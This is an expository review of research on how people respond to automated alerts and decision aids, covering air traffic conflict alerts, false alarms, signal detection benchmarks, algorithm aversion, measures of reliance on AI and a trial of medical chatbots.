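The look-ahead time involves a similar trade-off. Allendoerfer and colleagues point out that a short look-ahead produces alerts that are correct but too late, while a long one produces alerts about conflicts that would have resolved themselves. The shortest useful time depends on how long the controller takes to notice the alert, read the altitudes, decide and speak, and how long the pilot then takes to respond. A radio exchange about a manoeuvre takes about 11 seconds on average, and an airliner that is about to land needs 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing. Allendoerfer and colleagues therefore allow at least 20 seconds between the alert and any effect.

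### Acting on an alert and relying on silence

An alerting system affects what people do both when it sounds and when it is silent. Joachim Meyer called the first response compliance, which means acting as though there is a danger. He called the second reliance, which in this narrow sense means acting as though there is none, for instance by attending to other work.

How far a controller should comply with alerts depends on their positive predictive value, and how far to rely on silence depends on how often it means there is no conflict. In the example with the medium threshold, about one alert in eleven is real, but only about one silence in 99,000 occurs when there is a conflict. A controller who knew only these figures should check the alerts before acting on them and trust the silence almost completely. In principle, then, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should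 reduce only reliance.

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The student had to press a key when the gauge left its permitted range, which changed every 30 seconds. These failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and the other three had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect, one gave 32 false alarms, and one missed 32 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

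| Aid | Alerts that were real | Silent trials that were safe | Average time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.88 seconds |

Both imperfect aids were right in 48 of 80 trials, or 60 percent, but false alarms did more harm than misses. Misses did not reduce compliance, and students responded to alerts from the aid that missed failures in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect aid. With the aid prone to false alarms, they took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, probably because they checked the gauge first. They still reported a failure after 35 percent of the false alarms.

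The false alarms also reduced reliance, even though this aid never missed a failure and the students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. Even while the aid was silent, their tracking was worse than that of students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The frequent sounds may have disrupted the tracking, or students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert. False alarms are also more noticeable than misses, so they may have lowered the students' opinion of the aid in general.

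Other experiments found different effects on the second task. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Angela Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task similar to flying while an alert warned them about nearby aircraft. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied less, but their tracking improved. Ignoring an alert leaves more attention for flying than checking it does. Dixon's students may have felt unable to ignore their alerts, because more than half were real. *Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025), a guide for air traffic alerts, lists further conflicting results, including experiments in which misses also reduced compliance, and cites a 2017 study in which false alarms were not always worse than misses.

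### The 70 percent estimate

Wickens and Stephen Dixon gave the best-known estimate of how reliable an aid must be to be worth having. In 2007 they combined 35 comparisons, from 20 studies, of people's performance with and without an imperfect aid that diagnoses or detects something. The benefit increased roughly linearly with the aid's reliability and was zero at about 70 percent. Below that, people did better on average without the aid. Reliability mattered more when workload was high, probably because busy people depended on the aid even when it was poor. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite a 2013 meta-analysis of air traffic studies that gave a similar figure, 67 percent.

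The estimate is an average over very different tasks, so it is not a pass-or-fail standard for individual systems. For the icing aid, for example, the break-even point was about 83 percent. Dixon's two aids were equally reliable, but only the one prone to false alarms made students significantly worse at detecting failures than students without an aid.

Overall reliability is also misleading for rare events. If only one case in 1,000 is a real conflict, an alarm that never sounds is right 99.9 percent of the time. The system with a medium threshold is right 99 percent of the time, far above the limit of 70 percent, although 91 percent of its alerts are unneeded. In many laboratory experiments, real events are common enough that overall reliability is similar to the share of alerts that are real (the positive predictive value). In Dixon's experiment, half the trials contained a failure. A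 designer of conflict alerts needs to know both the positive predictive value and the share of conflicts missed, neither of which can be calculated from the 70 percent figure.

### Conflict alerts in American control facilities

The Federal Aviation Administration asked for the study by Allendoerfer and colleagues after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, in which the controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The National Transportation Safety Board had also concluded that controllers either did not notice an alert or did not act on it in 11 accidents between 2002 and 2006.

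Allendoerfer and colleagues matched computer records with voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts at five en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 17 terminal facilities, which handle them near airports. Controllers gave no response to 62 percent of the en-route alerts and 44 percent of the terminal ones. When they did respond to the situation, they acted before the alert 67 percent of the time. None of the 1,573 alerts in the full sample, which included those without voice recordings, ended in an operational error, the official term for controllers letting aircraft get too close.

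From these figures they estimated that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts were unneeded. They appear to have added the alerts that received no response to those that came after the controller had acted:

en route: 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.67 ≈ 0.87

terminal: 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.67 ≈ 0.82

The same researchers gave lower estimates of 62 and 44 percent in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), which match the shares of alerts that received no response. The higher estimates are closer to what a controller would call unneeded, because she learns nothing new from an alert about a problem she is already solving.

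Both estimates are based on the assumption that an alert was useless if the controller said nothing on the radio, which isn't always true. An alert might usefully prompt a controller to check a pair of aircraft, even if the controller decides that they will pass safely and says nothing. But two other findings support the high estimate. About 31 percent of the en-route alerts lasted no longer than one radar update, or 12 seconds, which is too short for any response to have ended them. And 52 percent of the aircraft in en-route alerts were on special flights, such as military training in reserved airspace, for which controllers had often agreed the flight paths beforehand.

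Even when controllers responded, they rarely treated the situation as an emergency. Of the aircraft that received any response, about 91 percent got traffic information and only about a third got a control instruction, such as a turn.

If most alerts are unneeded, controllers might start ignoring the real ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for this in radar records of 495 alerts at US en-route centres. They classed 45 percent of the alerts as false, with a range from 28 to 58 percent. This is much lower than 87 percent, probably in large part because they counted an alert about a real conflict as true even if the controller already knew about the conflict. Their conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers 497 alerts at five centres and reports that 47 percent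 were false.

Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded to them later. Losses of separation were not more common at these centres either. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the high rate of false alerts did not make controllers less responsive, and that the alert programs needed no substantial change.

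The exception was conflicts that were hard to visualise, for which controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less. Perhaps they failed to see these conflicts coming and then could not easily tell from the alert why the aircraft were in conflict. If so, a drawing of where the two aircraft would be when closest might help more than changing the threshold. Wickens and colleagues suggested modifying the system for this type of conflict.

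### The cry wolf effect in laboratories and hospitals

The cry wolf effect occurs when earlier false alarms make people less responsive to true ones. Alarm fatigue is the broader tendency to respond more slowly or less often when there are too many alarms, including valid ones that need no action.

Dixon's students showed the cry wolf effect by responding slowly to true alerts. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found a stronger form of it in 1995, when they told people that 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms in a task would be true. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. This is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true and she answers a quarter of them at random, she misses three quarters of the true ones. She would do better to answer all of them if misses do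 serious harm, or none if they do little.

Hospitals have many more alarms. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites studies in which 85 to 99.4 percent of clinical alarms were invalid and intensive care nurses faced as many as 350 alarms per bed per day. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had experienced more unneeded ones in the previous two hours. The study did not randomly assign the number of alarms, so busy periods may explain part of the delay.

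A low response rate alone does not show that people have stopped paying attention to alarms. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite a study in which anaesthetists responded to only 3.4 percent of alarms in the operating room. That rate would be appropriate if the other alarms needed no response. Evidence of a cry wolf effect has to show that people miss true alarms or respond to them late, which Wickens and colleagues tried to establish.

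Controllers probably differ from the students and nurses mainly in how much they can see without the alarm. A controller watches the traffic continuously, on the same screen that shows the alert, so she can often dismiss an unneeded alert at a glance and may already have dealt with a real one. Dixon's students had to stop tracking and do mental arithmetic to check an alert, and a nurse in a corridor may have to walk to another room. This makes ignoring an alarm more tempting for the nurse than for the controller. It is also more dangerous, because the nurse has less other evidence about the patient. Controllers also know that a missed conflict could be a disaster, while a student in an experiment loses only a small bonus.

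The field evidence does not prove that controllers are immune. All the centres that Wickens and colleagues studied had many false alerts, so the comparison could not show whether controllers would respond better if false alerts were rare. Accidents are also too rare for samples of this size. When an event does not occur in n independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For the 1,573 alerts without an operational error this is

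3 / 1,573 ≈ 0.0019

or about one in 520. A failure once in every few thousand alerts would be serious across a national system, and the study would probably not have found it. The 11 accidents that the Safety Board investigated show that controllers do sometimes fail to act on alerts, though not that earlier false alerts were the reason.

False alerts can also be far more common than in the American data. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of conflict alerts in West African upper airspace. Experts judged 313 of the 315 to be false. At that rate, a controller could see an alert almost every day for months without seeing a real one. Controllers there also had other tools to anticipate conflicts, such as a program that compares flight plans, which would make the alert easier to ignore and less dangerous to lose.

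### How unneeded alerts affect trust

The controllers may also have a good record because they understood most of their unneeded alerts. A controller can see that two aircraft were on converging paths and that the computer had no information about the turn.

In a 2007 driving simulator study, Monica Lees and John Lee compared two kinds of collision warning: false alarms, which had no apparent cause, and unnecessary alarms, which the driver could connect to something on the road. False alarms reduced drivers' trust and their compliance with later warnings, while unnecessary alarms tended to support both. An unnecessary alarm may show the driver that the system detects what it is supposed to detect, even if she didn't need help that time.

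This is a reason to keep false and unneeded alerts apart in the statistics. It is weaker evidence that a system can give unlimited unneeded alerts, because drivers in a simulator are not exposed to them for years. But people can want an alarm to stop even when they trust it to be correct. At one FAA facility, investigators found that someone had covered the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape, presumably because the sound was so disruptive.

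Even an alert that doesn't reduce trust takes attention. The controller has to stop what she was doing, examine the alert and then remember where she was. Allendoerfer and colleagues saw this as a reason to make reducing unneeded alerts a top priority, whereas Wickens and colleagues saw no need for a substantial change. They disagreed partly because they considered different harms. Wickens and colleagues looked for missed and delayed responses and did not find them. Neither study measured controllers' workload, so the effect of thousands of brief interruptions on it remains unknown.

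Designers can reduce that burden without raising the threshold. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend alerts that become more conspicuous as the danger grows, so that an early alert need not interrupt anyone, and a snooze function that silences an alert until the situation changes in a specified way. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin suggest that controllers should be able to tell the system that they have dealt with a conflict, while the system goes on monitoring it. They also describe areas in which the system suppresses conflict alerts because normal traffic there would constantly set them off. Controllers don't see the suppressed alerts, so reviewers examine 20 percent of them, and if one would have been appropriate, the alerts return.

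### A proposal to adjust alerts to a submarine crew's workload

All these remedies assume the controller can handle an alert equally well at any time. Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the number of alerts to the recipient's workload. Their example is the Fire Control Technician on a submarine, who tracks nearby ships and helps plan the use of weapons. In their scenario, the technician also monitors a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand devices. An AI system investigates suspicious events and writes out its reasoning for the technician to check.

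The display lists a rootkit, a hidden program that gives an intruder control of a computer, alongside outdated printer software. The crew can't fix some of the problems at sea, and other alerts never clear because they come from the way the system was installed. The technician learns to ignore the list. Minor alerts may also damage trust in important ones. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe experiments with eight signals in which errors in one quickly made people lose trust in the other seven, which were perfectly reliable.

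Conklin and colleagues want to estimate the technician's workload from data the submarine already records, because body sensors would be intrusive and fragile. Under their provisional rules, workload counts as high if, for example, the crew is tracking more than 15 other vessels, the submarine is at periscope depth, it has manoeuvred three or more times in the past hour, or a torpedo is in the water. A separate estimate covers exposure to attack, which rises when the submarine communicates with the outside world.

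The estimates of workload and exposure together set the threshold for showing an alert. During a quiet period with communications open, workload is low and exposure is high, so the system shows the technician more alerts. While the crew is evading a torpedo with no outside connection, the system holds back low-value alerts. For each alert, the AI can handle it and keep a record, ask the technician to check either the riskiest step in its reasoning or all of it, or send the case to experts on shore if the submarine can reach them.

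Raising the alert threshold when the technician is busy makes sense, because an unneeded alert does more harm then. But a higher threshold also means more misses, and the scheme depends on the AI to recognise which alerts have low value. Low exposure does not guarantee safety, because malicious software already on board can do damage without an outside connection. The technician may also start accepting whatever the AI decides. To counter this, Conklin and colleagues propose keeping every hidden alert for later inspection and regularly making the technician review some cases that the AI could have handled alone.

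Nobody has tested the system. Conklin and colleagues describe their central claim, that the submarine's data can predict how well a person reviews alerts, as a hypothesis. Some of their assumptions also conflict. They write that the conditions that raise workload also cut the crew off from help on shore. Under their rules, however, a submarine at periscope depth has a busy crew and may be able to communicate, while a deep one has a calmer crew and usually can't. A test would have to compare recorded data with how many real intrusions technicians catch at different times. If the data predict no more than the AI's confidence does, the scheme only ranks alerts by risk, as existing systems do.

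## Detection experiments: how much of an accurate aid people leave unused

A controller loses nothing by ignoring an alert about a conflict she has already solved, but people also ignore advice that would have saved them from a mistake. To measure how much this hurts performance, an experimenter has to know how well people do alone, how well the aid does alone, and how well people could do if they used the aid optimally. Experimenters can calculate the third using signal detection theory.

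### Sensitivity and the best possible combination

Suppose a screener looks for knives in X-ray images of baggage. Each image gives her an impression of how likely a knife is. The impressions vary from bag to bag, but on average they are stronger when there is a knife. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the impressions. Experimenters estimate it from her answers:

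d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and a d′ of 5 is nearly perfect. If the screener lowers her threshold for reporting a knife, her hits and false alarms both rise, but her d′ stays the same.

Suppose half the bags contain a knife and the screener has no bias towards either answer. She finds 77 percent of the knives and wrongly reports a knife in 23 percent of the other bags, so her d′ is 0.75 − (−0.75) = 1.5. An unbiased aid that is right 93 percent of the time has a d′ of 2.95.

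If the screener and the aid make their errors independently, she should add their two impressions together, each multiplied by the d′ of its source. In this weighted sum, the averages for bags with and without a knife lie d′₁² + d′₂² apart, and the standard deviation is the square root of the same number. Dividing one by the other gives

team d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²) = √(1.5² + 2.95²) ≈ 3.31

which corresponds to about 95 percent correct. If she always followed the aid, she would be right 93 percent of the time. If she flipped a coin whenever they disagreed, she would score the average of 77 and 93, or about 85 percent.

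She can reach 95 percent only if she knows how strong the aid's evidence is in each case. *Online Supplement 1* to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment on diagnostic aids, shows how to calculate the best possible score when the aid gives only a yes or no. After a "yes", the odds of a knife are 93 to 7, so she should overrule the aid only if her own impression favors "no knife" by more than about 13 to 1. In 1,000 bags, she would then correct about 12 of the aid's 70 errors and wrongly overrule about 6 of its 930 correct answers. Her score would be about 93.5 percent, only slightly better than the 93 percent she would get by copying the aid.

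When the aid is this much better than the person, ideal use of its yes-or-no answers means almost always following them. An observer who did not know the figures might mistake this for automation bias.

### Sorting blue and orange images

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) compared people's performance with several such benchmarks. Across three experiments, 113 adults played geologists sorting samples of a fictional mineral. Each sample was an image of blue and orange dots, with 52 percent in one colour on average, and participants had to decide which colour was dominant. After practising both ways, they each judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid.

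The aid was right 93 percent of the time (d′ = 3), and participants knew its accuracy. In the first and third experiments, it gave a colour and a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, it gave only the colour. After every image, participants learned whether they had been right, and in the third experiment they also won or lost five points.

Bartlett and McCarley calculated the d′ each participant would have achieved with each of seven strategies. The table shows how far each prediction exceeded the d′ participants actually reached with the aid, across all three experiments.

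| Strategy | What the person does | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Combines both sets of evidence, weighted by sensitivity | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Combines both sets of evidence with equal weights | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Adjusts her own threshold as far as the aid's answer warrants | 0.69 |
| Either is enough | Answers "orange" if she or the aid thinks so | 0.46 |
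| Best decides | Leaves every decision to the more sensitive of the two | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid in 93 percent of disagreements, chosen at random | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | Follows the aid in half of disagreements, chosen at random | −0.27 |

The aid raised people's d′ by 0.54 on average. Optimal weighting would have raised it by 1.54, so they got about a third of the possible gain. Their accuracy rose from roughly 84 percent alone to 90 percent with the aid, but the aid by itself scored 93 percent, and most of them would have done better by copying it.

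Probability matching came closest to participants' overall performance, but they were probably not using it, because their answers leaned towards the aid's much less than it predicts. Two other descriptions fitted about equally well. In one, people settle disagreements with the aid at random, and how often they follow it varies from person to person, from never to always. In the other, people rightly demand less evidence of their own for the colour the aid has named, but adjust their threshold only about half as far as would be ideal. Bartlett and McCarley thought the second more plausible, because it attributes the same tendency to all participants and because earlier research had found that people also adjust their thresholds too little when the frequency of signals changes.

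### Better aids, harder tasks and realistic images

If people adjust too little, they should waste more of a good aid than of a poor one. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, varied the aid's reliability and found this pattern. An aid that was right 60 percent of the time did not help, but people still came close to the best possible result because the best strategy was to give it almost no weight. Aids that were right 85 or 96 percent of the time did help, but people fell much further short of the best possible result.

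*Leaving money on the table* confirmed this with 127 participants and varied the difficulty of the task. People fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they most needed the aid.

In the three experiments of *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people used a 93 percent reliable aid to search X-ray images for a knife. Their performance came closest to the coin-flip strategy, so they used the aid less efficiently than the people judging coloured dots, even though the X-ray images were more realistic. It made little difference whether the aid's answer came before or after the image, or how common knives were.

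In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. People using a facial recognition system consistently did worse than the system alone, and their performance was again closest to the least efficient strategies. This is a concern for border control, where an officer's review of the computer's match is supposed to add accuracy.

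### Changing how the aid expresses its confidence

The most surprising result of 2017 was that people who saw a strength rating ("Orange 2.14") did no better than people who saw only "Orange".

Under the statistical model that generated the ratings, a rating of 2.14 meant that the aid was right with odds of about 600 to 1, while a rating of 0.2 meant odds of less than 2 to 1. About two thirds of the aid's errors would come from the one image in seven rated below 0.5. A participant who judged those images herself and copied the aid on the rest would have been right about 95 or 96 percent of the time, without doing any arithmetic.

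But the participants knew only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. Nobody had told them what counted as high, so the rating was clearly in the wrong form. The obvious remedy was to convert it for them.

Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal*, compared five formats in three experiments. The same 93 percent reliable aid presented its strength of evidence as the raw value, as a likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence was under one colour than the other), as a confidence rating, in words, or in words combined with a spatial display. People performed about equally badly with all five. Bartlett and McCarley concluded that changing the format is unlikely to dramatically improve how people use such aids.

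This result suggests that a better form doesn't always help. In the mammogram problems, people got more answers right with counts than with percentages, but they couldn't answer without using the figures. People could do the dot task without looking at the rating, and Bartlett and McCarley suspected that they ignored it to save effort. If so, a clearer format wouldn't have helped them.

Bartlett and McCarley cite several other experiments in which people did better with graded warnings than with plain yes-or-no ones, and two that found no benefit. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots stalled less often when they saw the icing aid's current confidence. They had a stronger reason to look at it than people judging dots, because each dot judgement ended with one answer, while the pilots could follow the confidence as it changed and reverse a manoeuvre that wasn't working.

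### Camouflaged soldiers and algorithm aversion

Bartlett and McCarley measured the loss but did not ask people why they underused the aid. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues had studied the reasons fifteen years earlier, in 2002, in three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students searched images for a target with help from either an automated aid or, supposedly, another person. They were biased towards their own judgement. Even after learning that the aid had made far fewer errors than they had, most chose to have their reward depend on their own answers rather than the aid's.

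The students rated automated aids more highly than human ones but were more likely to disregard the automated ones. Dzindolet and her co-authors proposed that people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, so its errors stand out and damage trust more than the same errors by a person would. McCarley later found, in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, that a person working with an automated aid was a much less efficient team than two people working together.

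In 2003 Dzindolet's group looked more closely at trust. Students viewed slides of terrain around Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Swanson (2010), in a master's thesis on aided detection, cites these experiments as evidence that users expect an aid to outperform them even when they know it is imperfect.

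Explaining why the aid might err restored much of this trust. For example, a program that looks for human shapes will sometimes report a human-shaped shadow as a soldier. But the explanation increased students' trust and reliance even when the aid performed worse than they did. It was accurate about how errors arise but didn't cover how many there would be, and the students seem to have taken it as reassurance about the number too.

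Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave this reaction to errors its usual name, algorithm aversion, in 2015. Their participants chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and so make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it beat the person. In later experiments, people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

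In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to numerical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, so the aversion is not a general dislike of machines. The preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was the participants' own estimate, and among people with forecasting experience. Dzindolet's students and Bartlett and McCarley's participants worked under the conditions least favourable to an algorithm, because they could compare the aid's answers with their own and saw its errors as they happened.

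### Separating how much people rely from when they rely

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that judging reliance by outcomes can lead to contradictory diagnoses. If people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they must have followed it too little. Yet when researchers count the errors in such experiments, most often come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like following the AI too much.

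Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. They exclude cases where the person and the AI agree, because nobody can tell whose answer the person followed.

Suppose a radiologist disagrees with an AI on 100 scans. Sixty of the scans are clear, and the AI is right on 80 percent of them. The other 40 are blurred, and the AI is right on only 30 percent of them. The radiologist follows the AI on 50 clear scans and 20 blurred ones, so her reliance level is 70 percent.

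| Strategy for the 100 disagreements | Expected right answers |
|---|---|
| Always keep her own answer | 40 |
| Always follow the AI | 60 |
| What she actually does | 62 |
| Follow the AI 70 times, on the best occasions | 72 |
| Follow the AI on every clear scan and no blurred one | 76 |

The baseline is the better of the two blanket rules, here 60. The benchmark is the best anyone could do with the information available, here 76. The difference of 16 is what a perfect decision-maker would gain from having both sources, and Guo and colleagues express the losses as shares of it:

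reliance loss = (76 − 72) / 16 = 25 percent

discrimination loss = (72 − 62) / 16 ≈ 63 percent

This radiologist's reliance loss comes from following the AI 70 times instead of 60, and her discrimination loss from following it on the wrong scans. Showing her that the AI does badly on blurred images could recover much more of the possible gain than telling her to trust it less, which could recover at most a quarter.

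A simpler method is to count correct switches. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, mention two such measures, which Max Schemmer and co-authors introduced in 2023. The first is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. The radiologist did so in 46 of 60 cases, or 77 percent. The second is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. The radiologist did so in 16 of 40 cases, or 40 percent. These figures correctly suggest that she follows the AI too readily.

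But the perfect decision-maker in the last row of the table would score only 80 and 70 percent. By this count she would make 12 errors of overreliance and 12 of underreliance, although she could not have avoided any of them with the information she had. The counts therefore include errors due to bad luck as well as bad judgement. They also give every error the same weight, whether the AI's answer was slightly or far more likely to be right than the person's.

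Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Gagan Bansal and co-authors, people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and none of the explanations people were shown significantly reduced this loss. The original analysis had attributed the explanations' failure to help to overreliance. People did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little.

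In another of the three, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at it than they were. Almost any use of their own judgement lowered their score, and even a perfect decision-maker would have gained only a little from using that judgement. The experiment could therefore show whether people deferred to the AI, but it could show very little about whether they could combine its advice with their own judgement.

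The method has two drawbacks. People must give their own answer before they see the AI's, which may change how they treat the advice. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is different. If each review appears only once, an algorithm searching for the best strategy can memorize the right answer to each one, which makes the benchmark unrealistically high. Guo and colleagues used this benchmark in their main analysis, which exaggerates how much people could have gained, but they checked their conclusions with a more cautious one that groups similar cases.

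In a trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had teams drawn from 23 experienced players answer questions, see the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then give a final answer. They report that teams missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to benefit from a correct AI answer and were misled by a wrong one 1.7 percent of the time, and conclude that underreliance was the larger problem. But when a team and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was barely better than chance at showing who was right. Some of the missed opportunities may therefore have been reasonable decisions that turned out to be wrong.

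### Whether "underuse" is a fair verdict

All the benchmarks treat a rejected correct answer as waste. A person who rejects one might have a good reason.

An aid is right less often when someone disagrees with it than it is overall. In 1,000 bags, the screener with 77 percent accuracy and her 93 percent accurate aid disagree on about 265. The aid is right in 211 of these cases, or 80 percent, and she is right in 54. For someone who is right 84 percent of the time alone, like the average participant in the 2017 experiments, the aid is right in about 72 percent of disagreements. These participants should still have followed the aid in most disagreements, but their reluctance was less unreasonable than the aid's overall accuracy suggests.

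Blame can change the calculation. Suppose that an officer gets into more trouble for following a machine into an error than for making the same error herself. If the trouble is k times as great, and the aid is right in a share q of disagreements, she does better to follow it only if

q > k / (1 + k)

With q at 80 percent, she should keep her own answer whenever k is more than about 4. An employer who wants her to follow the aid instead has to change the penalties. If overruling the aid brings more blame, the same calculation would favor following it even when she has good reason to doubt it. In Bartlett and McCarley's third experiment, every error lost five points regardless of who had suggested the answer, and people still underused the aid, so blame can't fully explain the underuse.

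People may also reasonably doubt the stated accuracy. A manufacturer's 93 percent comes from test cases, which may be easier than the cases people face. Bartlett and McCarley's participants could check the figure only slowly. A typical participant would have seen three or four errors in the 50 practice trials, and four errors in 50 give a 95 percent confidence interval of 81 to 98 percent for the true accuracy. After practice, a cautious participant couldn't rule out that the aid was no more accurate than she was.

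This justification is weaker after another 100 trials with feedback, and it doesn't explain the experiments that varied reliability. Someone who discounts every stated accuracy by a sensible amount should still rely much more on an excellent aid than on a mediocre one. Participants increased their reliance too little as the aid improved, which is hard to defend as caution, so "underuse" seems a fair description of their behavior in laboratory detection tasks.

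Assuming that people should have relied more on the aid is less safe outside the laboratory, because they may know something the aid doesn't. People in the dot task had no such information, but a physician who discounts an AI prediction may have just spoken to the patient. People can also judge better than the aid in a recognisable part of the work, even if they are worse overall.

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found a part of fact-checking that people did better than an AI. Their AI and a pool of human raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by a language model were accurate. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time and individual raters 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3 percent of the time. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the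 rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. Because the sentences were sorted automatically by the AI's confidence, no rater had to interpret a confidence score, which Bartlett and McCarley's participants had failed to do.

Jain and colleagues then gave the raters ten different forms of AI assistance on the difficult sentences. Showing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence led people to accept its errors. Showing only the search results and quotations the AI had found helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, and overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent. This changed the content as well as the format, because it removed the AI's conclusion and left raters to judge the material themselves. Similarly, a misleading AI harmed nurses' performance less when it highlighted data without making a prediction.

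The advantage disappeared as the raters gained practice. Even the search results stopped helping them, and the forms of assistance that included a verdict made them less accurate. An experienced rater would therefore have been right to disregard the assistant's verdict, though the same choice would have looked stubborn in the first weeks of such a job.

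## Chat assistants that hold the right answer: medical and industrial trials

A chat assistant is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, replies in text to whatever a person types. Users have to ask for help in their own words, whereas the fact-checkers in Jain's experiments received the AI's help automatically with each sentence. A model that can answer correctly when a researcher pastes in a complete case can still leave an ordinary user with the wrong answer, because the user decides what to tell it and what to take from the reply.

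### Members of the public with medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this difference for medical advice in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine). Their trial recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Each participant read a scenario, such as a 20-year-old student suddenly getting a very severe headache at the cinema. They then chose one of five steps, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

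Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best step for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that a sensible person should consider. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to decide what mattered, as a real patient would.

The experimenters randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which was told to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's. Each participant judged up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

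When the experimenters gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. Participants using the same models did so in no more than 34.5 percent of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded (odds of 1 to 2), then about 47 percent of the control group did.

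The models were much weaker at choosing the next step, which they got right in 56.3 percent of cases on their own. Participants with a chatbot got it right in no more than 44.2 percent, about the same as the control group. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that correct information went unused when participants identified conditions than when they chose the next step, because the models often got the next step wrong themselves.

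The 94.9 percent may also overstate the models' accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong conditions. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to include a correct one.

### Where the correct condition was lost

Bean and colleagues also counted how often the models mentioned a relevant condition during the conversations, which shows at what point the answer was lost. The table gives the share of cases with at least one relevant condition.

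| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's replies to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
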